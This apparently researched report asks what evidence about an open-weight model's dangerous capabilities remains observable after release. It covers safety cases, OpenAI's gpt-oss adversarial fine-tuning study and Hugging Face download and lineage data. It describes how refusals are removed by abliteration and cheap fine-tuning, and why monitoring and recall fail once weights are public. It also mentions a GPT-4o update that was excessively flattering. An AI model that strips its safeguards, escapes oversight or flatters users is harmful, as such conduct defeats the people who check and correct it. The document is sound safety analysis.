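# What remains observable after an AI model's weights are openly released

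## What an inability claim is and what changes when the weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and, with enough computing power, run. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi series are released this way. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, treats them as central to the debate on openness because they capture what the model has learned. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its company's servers, and users reach it through an interface that the company runs (an API).

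A company can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall the copies others have made, and it sees very little of what they do with them. A few things remain visible. Model hubs, the sites where people publish and download models (such as Hugging Face, ModelScope and the Ollama library), count downloads. People who alter a model often post the result. Outside laboratories test the published file, users discuss it in public, and occasionally an attack or an unprotected server shows a model in use. The value of this evidence depends on what the developer claimed about the model. For dangerous abilities, developers often claim that the model lacks them and would still lack them after someone had tried hard to bring them out.

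### What people do to published weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. It costs far less than training a model from nothing. Other people merge the weights of two models, or compress them: a quantized copy stores the numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model can pick up abilities without sharing a single number with the old one. All the products of this work are derivatives, and plenty of them exist for dull and legitimate reasons. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, mention better service for languages that large companies neglect. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.)

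Refusal removal is a more worrying change. It alters the weights so that a model stops declining the harmful requests its developers trained it to decline. One common method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments available to AI developers into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or if a credible head of security vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

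Publishing the weights undermines most of these arguments. Control arguments depend on the weights being secure. Trustworthiness arguments depend on the model continuing to behave as its developer trained it to, which nobody can promise about copies that strangers may retrain. Deferring to an AI adviser doesn't solve this problem, since the adviser would have to vouch for those same copies. Inability arguments remain. Clymer and colleagues define inability as systems being too weak to be dangerous even if the developer open-sourced them and lifted every restriction, so their definition already covers open weights.

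Unfortunately, the inability argument stops working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but as weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicts that inability arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. A company that hosts its model can then argue that the model is controlled or trustworthy, but a company that publishes the weights has no obvious alternative.

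*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. The template starts from a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the paper's example, the system would raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators can't test this on real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must find a string hidden in a practice system. They set the pass mark by estimating or measuring how well people at each skill level perform without the model. Then they run the model, and they must show that they tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

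That effort is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps, and fine-tuning. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. The template records objections of this kind as "defeaters". One that is hard to answer is that a state may hold a private database of software flaws, and fine-tuning the model on it could bring out more capability than the evaluators saw.

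### The claim in symbols

Write w for the published weights and m for a modification, meaning anything that an attacker might do to the weights or build around them. Let S(m(w)) be the score of the modified model on the dangerous task. The highest score within reach of a budget B is then

C(B) = max { S(m(w)) : cost(m) ≤ B }

and the inability claim is that C(B) < T, where T is the score at which the model would start to give real help with the harm in question.

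Leaving the file unchanged counts as one of the modifications and uses none of the budget. The released file's score is therefore only one of the scores over which the maximum is taken, and seldom the highest. The claim has to cover every version within the budget because an attacker, not the developer, chooses which one to use and can choose the best. A developer who tries twenty of these modifications learns only that C(B) is at least the highest of the twenty scores, whereas the claim is that C(B) is below T. One modified copy that reaches T within the budget refutes the claim, but no number of failed attempts proves it.

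Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety, a wide gap between T and the best score anyone has found. The width of that gap is a judgment call, and research offers little help with it yet. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that work on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although pruning, merging, quantization and distillation can also impair a model's safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an open problem.

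C(B) can also rise while the file stays the same. More modifications fit under B as computing gets cheaper, and people invent new ones. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially raised the effective abilities of existing models by having them write out their reasoning before answering.

B has to be the budget of the richest actor who might share a modified model. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the model developer's own. A separate claim for ordinary users, with a small B, would hold only until a professional team did the expensive work once and posted the result, because everyone else could then download it. Tse and colleagues do ask model developers to assess the most that a well-resourced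 actor could extract.

Developers often also make a weaker claim about marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other available tools and models. If A(B) is the best score achievable with the same budget without the new model, this claim concerns how far C(B) exceeds A(B). It can hold even when the inability claim fails, if another published model already has the same capability. Tse and colleagues warn that small additions, each acceptable alone, can compound over successive releases.

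### Whether a model will and whether it can

A model can get the same low score on a dangerous task by refusing it or by trying and failing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused. An inability claim concerns only capability, which is whether the model is able to do the task, and not compliance, which is whether it will.

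Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but does not remove what it knows. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, calls it "behavioral, not epistemic". Inventors have reported defences that resist thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that outside testers have generally overcome these defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For any realistic B, then, refusals do not reduce C(B), and a safety case should not count them.

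Capability is harder to change. An attacker can raise it by training the model on material from the dangerous field, which takes data and skill as well as money, and a developer can lower it by keeping such material out of the original training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that, in joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. But according to Casper and colleagues, a filtered model from that project could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. This is a good reason to count search tools among the modifications m.

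A public copy that performs the dangerous task would be evidence against an inability claim. Copies with their refusals removed, even a thousand of them, show that people want compliant models and can get them, which any serious inability claim already assumes.

### Checking the claim after release

Safety engineers do not regard a safety case as finished at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on AI safety cases for leaving out the rest of a system's life. It points to military systems, whose owners keep re-evaluating their plans for possible problems until the system is decommissioned, a step that does not exist for a downloaded model.

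The main proposal for AI is the dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and colleagues put forward in 2024. According to the summary in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the developer ties the case's claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and revises the case, partly automatically, as the readings change. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) had already suggested attaching such indicators to a case's assumptions as well as its claims. For open weights, a field indicator is a measurement taken after release that shows whether an assumption of the safety case still holds.

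The idea of a safety performance indicator comes from self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, where the safety standard UL 4600 requires it. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard, which defines an indicator as a metric, supported by evidence, with a threshold that a claim in the safety case depends on. Lagging indicators count past events, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as a fail-safe that keeps triggering, give warning before a loss. The standard does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

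Ratiu and colleagues divide the use of indicators into defining them, collecting the readings and responding to violations. A carmaker can do all three, because its vehicles send it data and it can update their software remotely, restrict where they drive or take the whole fleet off the road. The publisher of a model's weights can define as many indicators as it likes, but it depends on other people for most of the readings and has few ways to respond to violations.

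The inability template has the same gap. To deal with unforeseen kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They acknowledge that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline once others can copy it, and conclude that the safety case for such a system needs more foresight. Clymer and colleagues offer developers two protections against later modification. One is continuous monitoring, which they say requires secure weights and so is unavailable after publication. The other is a forecast of the model's abilities with a comfortable margin, which developers can still use.

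### Hosted and open-weight models compared

| Signal or power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The developer can log them | Lost for private copies; companies that run the model for customers can log their own traffic |
| User accounts | The developer can check, limit and ban users | Lost; hubs and hosting companies know only their own account holders |
| Fine-tuning jobs | The developer can inspect the data and the customer | Lost, unless whoever did the work publishes the result |
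| Incident reports | The developer can match a report with its logs | Mostly pass to outsiders; the developer may hear of an incident but has no logs to match |
| Power to patch | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version; users decide whether to adopt it |
| Power to withdraw | Complete | The developer can stop its own downloads; existing copies stay |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the power to patch and withdraw with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which Hugging Face users were downloading more than three million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in closing the download page, which slows the spread, and in publishing a safer replacement that makes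 the old model obsolete.

Some prompts to the largest models remain observable after the weights are published. *Beyond Release* (2025) stresses that published weights still need computing infrastructure to serve them, and Tse and colleagues note that the biggest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run. Customers who lack these can use a hosting company, which can then see their prompts and decide whether to tell the developer about them. But an attacker who can run the model privately has every reason to do so, so hosting logs are least informative about the users who matter most.

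*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that hosted models share the fine-tuning weakness. It cites an experiment that broke safety training with as few as ten examples, for under $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The attack worked on the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open-weight Llama-2. This is a fair point against treating hosted models as tamper-proof, but it is a weaker objection when the question is what can be observed, because a company that runs its own fine-tuning service can examine the account, the dataset and the resulting model. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised datasets as an unsolved problem. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also catalogued gaps and open questions in the monitoring of deployed AI systems generally, drawing on three workshops and a literature review.

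Publication does add one source of evidence, which is outside laboratories' tests of modified versions of the model. The UK AI Security Institute explains that tests which only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess risks from modifying a model, whereas full access allows more rigorous worst-case estimates. The company decides who gets that access to a hosted model. Once the weights are published, any laboratory that can pay for the computing may fine-tune the model, give it tools and look for a version that scores higher than the developer's best. A higher score raises the known lower bound on C(B), which a log of prompts rarely does.

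## OpenAI's gpt-oss and an inability claim for weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, most of them stored at low precision so that it runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. A small company or a keen individual could therefore run it privately. OpenAI could not recall the weights after release, so it made its safety argument in advance, mainly in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and an accompanying research paper.

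The argument depends on "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI made an inability claim, that attackers could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High in biology or cybersecurity, and a marginal-risk claim, that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the tests, thought the model was too far from High in that area for extra fine-tuning to matter.

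### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have a system as good, so the test was demanding in this respect.

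The difference between retraining gpt-oss and building an equivalent model is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker must therefore be short mainly of expertise, data and money for the failed experiments that come before a final training run.

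The adversarial training had two parts. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to almost zero while scores on a general science test held up. The researchers then used domain training to try to raise the model's abilities. They gave it a web browser and practice on expert material for biology, and a command-line terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

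OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted product. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, the last two of which came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI did no adversarial training on these three, which probably made gpt-oss look more capable relative to them. Erring in that direction is cautious when arguing that a release adds little, but it left open how dangerous the other three could become with such training.

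### Biology results

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own and compared the scores with those of human experts, mostly people with doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Information and planning across the stages of making a threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Obscure practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Above 63%, not above 80% |
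| ProtocolQA | Fixes for errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% for the experts' consensus; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixes for errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge as well. The numbers differ slightly because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one. Compared with DeepSeek R1-0528, the fine-tuned model was slightly better on ProtocolQA and clearly better on TroubleshootingBench, and any difference on the long-form questions was within the noise. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, then helped run four more automated tests.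 On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points above R1-0528 with a browser.

The modified model was close to the threshold. It beat the expert baseline on long-form questions and most individual experts on tacit knowledge, and was clearly worse than experts only at debugging laboratory protocols. The inability claim in biology therefore rests largely on the two debugging tests.

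According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the gain in biology came from the anti-refusal training and the browser. The specialist data, which takes the most skill to assemble, contributed less. This matters to anyone monitoring model hubs because it suggests that an ordinary copy with its refusals removed and a search tool attached would have most of the biology gain of the most dangerous version OpenAI made.

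OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had made a difference, the researchers trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving, to stop refusing. The two then reached similar biology scores. Wallace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker may gain little by restoring data whose absence did not visibly lower the scores. Yet they also list restoring the filtered documents among the things that might raise the scores. The experiment can't settle whether it would, because a model can often learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, which makes halving the data a poor test of removing it.

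### Cybersecurity results

The model was further from the threshold in hacking. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the version with domain training scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the version without that training was within the margin of error. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out an attack in several steps. Every model scored 0% on these without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that models had some success with hints, but its model card states that none solved any scenario.

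An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far that would go by fitting a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. The attempts are independent when α is 1, and each extra attempt helps less when α is lower. On the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The researchers think a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

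The figure of 367 runs is probably a long extrapolation, since OpenAI's standard procedure was 16 runs per challenge. Needing that many runs is also an expense rather than an inability, and the expense falls whenever computing gets cheaper.

The reasons the model failed are more worrying than its scores. It misjudged time limits, used its tools badly, abandoned promising approaches too early, and did not open the browser in 74% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues regard these as failures of general competence at long tasks, which would explain why training on hacking exercises added so little. But other people are working on these weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons. Better agent software (the program that manages a model's tools and memory) might fix some of them without any change to the weights.

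### What the authors and the reviewers doubted

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent software was basic, although other researchers had already improved results by having a model delegate work to subordinate agents. Some scores had margins of error several points wide, and most of the tests were harmless proxies for steps in a real attack. The model card describes the biology tests as run under "maximum elicitation conditions", but describes the results of the professional hacking challenges as probably lower bounds. It is safer to treat both sets of results as lower bounds.

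OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reported in October that it had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR counted five of the urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. Some of the recommendations changed the experiment. For instance, OpenAI added training on deliberately corrupted laboratory protocols because METR had asked for data closer to ProtocolQA.

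METR had singled out ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four established biology tests on which o3 did not already exceed the expert baseline. Another reviewer recommended dropping the test from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined because dropping it would have left a major gap.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. The company told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. This is a serious gap in the argument because outsiders who check a score still cannot tell whether it meets the criteria for High.

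The review also had narrow terms. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. The early results METR saw came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. OpenAI also did not ask about actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, without malicious intent, heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. A novice could then download those weights without needing a seven-figure budget.

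In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, fit OpenAI's description of High in biology, and a 35% chance that o3 would. Greenblatt praises the choice of reviewers and tentatively supports the release, but does not accept that the tests rule High out, and describes the elicitation effort as low or moderate. The o3 estimate is more damaging, because if OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below High, a finding that gpt-oss is no better than o3 offers little reassurance.

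Others in the same discussion thought the danger overstated. One commenter argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks, citing its much worse results on unusual or private ones, and that the model posed almost no risk. Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible. A commenter with laboratory experience objected instead that the skills that matter at the bench, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, are hard to write down, so existing tests have limited power to predict real risk in either direction.

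### From assumptions to field indicators

As before, C(B) is the best score that any modification within budget B can reach, and T is the dangerous score. OpenAI showed that the best score it reached, S*, is roughly level with o3's score or below it. It can conclude from this that C(B) < T only if o3 scores below T, C(B) is not much higher than S*, and the tests measure the right thing. Each of these assumptions can fail after release, and public evidence could reveal each failure, at least in principle.

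| Assumption | Field indicator that would show it failing | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's elicitation came close to the model's maximum | A modified gpt-oss-120b scores clearly higher on the same tests, for a seven-figure sum or less | A laboratory with the tests and a large computing budget |
| Nobody with more than a seven-figure budget will retrain the model and share the result | A heavily retrained derivative in biology or security appears on a model hub | Anyone who watches the hubs, if the publisher names the source |
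| A seven-figure budget keeps buying about as much as it did in August 2025 | The price of comparable training falls, or someone publishes a cheaper method | Researchers who track computing prices and training methods |
| Simple tools give a fair picture | The unchanged weights solve a cyber range with better agent software | Security researchers, at modest cost |
| o3 is below High | OpenAI reclassifies o3, or publishes a threshold that o3 meets | OpenAI |
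| The tests track real danger | Novices with the model succeed at laboratory work that its test scores suggested they could not do | A biosecurity group running a controlled trial |
| Other open-weight models are about as capable (marginal-risk claim only) | Similar adversarial training raises gpt-oss much further than its rivals | A laboratory willing to train several models |

The table omits download counts because no assumption in OpenAI's argument depends on how many people have the model. The number of downloads affects how much harm would follow if the claim were false, but it isn't evidence about whether the claim is false.

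OpenAI did not publish a threshold for any of these indicators, such as a five-point rise on ProtocolQA, or a commitment to a specific response if one was crossed.

### What has been seen since release

There is almost no public evidence on the first and most important assumption. No outside laboratory appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's adversarial training on gpt-oss-120b, in either biology or cybersecurity. The lack of a published repeat is only weak evidence that the claim holds, because the experiment would be hard to repeat. OpenAI understandably described its training only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private, and it has not published the tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI does not seem to have repeated the experiment either, since its online model card still gives the findings of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning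 conference, in 2026 with the same main comparison against o3.

Work on other models suggests that OpenAI's list of methods may have been incomplete. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that several older open-weight models became more capable at harmful chemistry tasks after training on harmless-looking answers from a stronger hosted model. If the same is true of gpt-oss, how capable it can become at harmful tasks depends partly on how good other companies' models become.

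OpenAI itself produced a notable derivative, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are fine-tuned to sort content according to a policy the user supplies. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI applies its earlier worst-case findings to these models without new adversarial training, because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That inference is sensible for a developer that knows exactly what went into the derivative, but an observer can't make it about a stranger's upload with a two-line description.

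Nobody appears to have shown that a derivative made outside OpenAI reaches High, but it is unclear how anyone outside OpenAI could show this while the thresholds are unpublished. Security researchers have found malware that calls gpt-oss-20b, which is evidence of use but not of a new level of ability.

Informal reports have mostly described gpt-oss as weak. *gpt oss is an extremely stupid model*, a forum post from September 2025, describes a role-playing exercise in which the model continued an email log as the wrong character more than half the time, and could not work out the purpose of the exercise even when asked directly. The exercise tested the unmodified model on a task far from biology or hacking, so it provides little evidence about C(B), though it suggests that the benchmarks may have overstated how capable the model was before any modification.

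Other models have since far surpassed the comparison set of August 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this later, hosted OpenAI model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored 68% on World-Class Biology, which SecureBio had also run on gpt-oss. Open-weight models are not far behind. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, a different biology test, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%. There seems to be no published direct comparison between Kimi K3 and a fine-tuned gpt-oss, but it would be surprising if gpt-oss did better.

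This strengthens the marginal-risk claim, since a sensible attacker would now start from a newer model, but not the inability claim. C(B) for gpt-oss has not fallen and may have risen, since better models can write its training data and build its tools. A developer who relies on marginal risk also depends on what others release, and Wallace and colleagues themselves want developers to consider absolute risk too.

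### Stating the claim as a cost

An inability claim can also take the form of a price. Let R(T) be the cost of the cheapest modification that brings the model up to the dangerous score:

R(T) = min { cost(m) : S(m(w)) ≥ T }

Provided some modification would get there eventually, C(B) < T is true exactly when R(T) > B. The two statements are logically the same, but the second makes it much easier to see the claim age. R(T) falls over time for the same reasons that C(B) rises. If it halves every h years and the attacker's budget stays fixed, the claim lapses after

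h × log₂(R(T) / B) years.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the cheapest route to High costs $40 million at release, that the attacker has $5 million, and that the cost halves every year. The cost starts at eight times the attacker's budget, so the claim holds for three years. A developer who published such figures would let others work out approximately when to reassess the claim. OpenAI gave a budget but no estimate of R(T), so nobody can do this calculation for gpt-oss. The model card does list estimates of future costs as a follow-up item, in response to a reviewer's question about the cost of adversarial fine-tuning.

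The nearest thing to a measured R(T) comes from a data-filtering project by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training stage. In a milder version, used for part of the training, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

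The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but matched the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers measured. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text, the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

This safety claim is better formed than OpenAI's. The target is the score of an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered data, so there is no secret threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also quantify how much training the models resist. Because they released the models, any laboratory can refute the claim by restoring the capability with less training, and everyone can check the result. The field indicator is the smallest amount of training published as sufficient to restore the capability.

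The largest attack used little text, though, equal to about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens on which each model was originally trained. A seven-figure budget would pay for training a model of this size on far more text than that. The result also covers only the attacks the researchers tried. None of their defences held when an attacker combined fine-tuning with documents that supplied the missing information.

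*Deep Ignorance* probably got a different result from OpenAI's halving experiment because it filtered more thoroughly. Discarding every document with two suspicious terms leaves a model much less to learn from than cutting a dataset in half. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* are about a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b and were weak to begin with. One commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed too little about how much its own filter removed, and how carefully, for anyone to judge what the filter did.

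In this form, OpenAI's claim for gpt-oss might have been that raising the model's ProtocolQA score to the 54% expert baseline would cost at least a stated number of dollars, using the best methods known in August 2025. OpenAI could have lowered the figure each year as prices fell, and an outside laboratory could have disproved the claim by reaching the baseline for less.

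## Hugging Face download logs and declared family trees

The easiest evidence to find about a published model is on its page at a model hub. Hugging Face runs the biggest hub, with more than three million models according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Anyone can look up how many times a model was downloaded in the past 30 days and which other models people say they made from it. Both are popular measures of how far a model has spread, but the download count is not a count of people, and the list of derivatives is only as complete and accurate as uploaders make it, through honesty and care.

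### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on the hub is stored in a folder of files called a repository. A large model's weights may fill dozens of files, and the repository also holds small files such as config.json, which describes the model's structure. If every file counted, one person downloading one large model could add dozens to its download count. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face avoids this by choosing a "query file" for each type of model, usually config.json. Its servers add one to the model's count whenever a computer requests that file.

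The request can be a GET, which retrieves the file, or a HEAD, which retrieves only details such as its size or version. When a program that already has the model checks for updates, the check can therefore count as a download even though it transfers no weights.

Hugging Face has a separate rule for counting downloads of GGUF, a format that can pack a whole model into one file and is common for quantized copies on home computers. It counts every GGUF file, since most users fetch only one, so someone who copies a repository with ten quantized versions registers ten downloads. The system can also undercount. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that nothing registers if users fetch the weights without requesting a recognised query file.

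Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that the standard download figures are not deduplicated by user. If a company has 30 servers that each request a model's config.json once a day, they add 900 to the model's count in 30 days. A second company that downloads the model once, copies it to its own storage and serves a million customers adds one. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a stricter rule for datasets, under which everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download.

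Some download figures are hard to believe. In a complaint titled *Report*, the user llama-anon asked whether a counter was broken because it showed 758 million downloads of one model in a month. All-time totals also sometimes fall. In June 2026, the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days, according to daily readings in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it. Until it is fixed, estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next will sometimes give a negative number.

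A developer can see more about downloads of its own models. Hugging Face sells large customers a log of every download request, with the time, the country, the software used and a scrambled identifier for the user or IP address. This is probably the closest a publisher of weights can get to a hosted service's logs. The log covers only repositories in the developer's own account, so it doesn't show who downloads derivatives published by others. It also doesn't show what anyone does after the download.

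### How a derivative gets linked to its parent

Most models on the hub have a model card, a text file that describes them. At the top of the card is a block of labelled fields, and one of these, base_model, holds the name of the parent. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes how the link works:

1. The uploader enters the parent's name in the base_model field, or several names if the new model is a merge.
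2. The hub infers the relationship, which can be fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy. (An adapter is a small set of changes that a user loads on top of the unmodified parent.)
3. The uploader can overrule the hub's guess in a second field.
4. The hub shows the parent on the new model's page and lets users search for everything derived from that parent.

The documentation describes no step that compares a derivative's weights with those of its declared parent. If the uploader leaves the parent field blank, the derivative has no visible parent. Many software libraries fill in parts of the model card automatically, which probably reduces accidental omissions but doesn't prevent uploaders from hiding the source.

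Even careful uploaders can mislabel a model. In *docs*, a note on a change to one model card, Snider and Virgil explain that they had labelled a derivative of Google's Gemma 4 as a quantized copy. It was a fine-tune, because they had merged the results of extra training into the weights. Before the correction, anyone counting only models labelled as fine-tunes would have missed it.

### A corrected count from the company's own logs

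*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to clean up the download figures. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The corrected total was 2.2 billion, although the paper's introduction gives 1.7 billion.

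*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports public download counts collected in March 2025. The highest uncorrected count for a single model was 2.17 billion, about as large as the corrected total for the entire hub.

Even after repeat requests were removed, Longpre and colleagues found that old models had implausibly many downloads because outdated software kept fetching them. For instance, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloaded a small model called OPT-125M in its automatic tests. For many of their results, the researchers therefore counted only downloads made within a year of the model's creation.

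The rule is sensible for measuring popularity but poorly suited to an inability claim, which has to hold for as long as people have the weights. Under that rule, gpt-oss-120b would have dropped out of the count in August 2026.

Two other choices leave out models that a safety researcher might want to see. The 200-download minimum excludes about a million models. They had only 2.4% of the downloads, so omitting them matters little for economic analysis, but a single capable user could do harm with a dangerous derivative. Longpre and colleagues also included only models that were still public when they collected the data, so the study is missing the whole download history of any model that Hugging Face or the uploader had already deleted.

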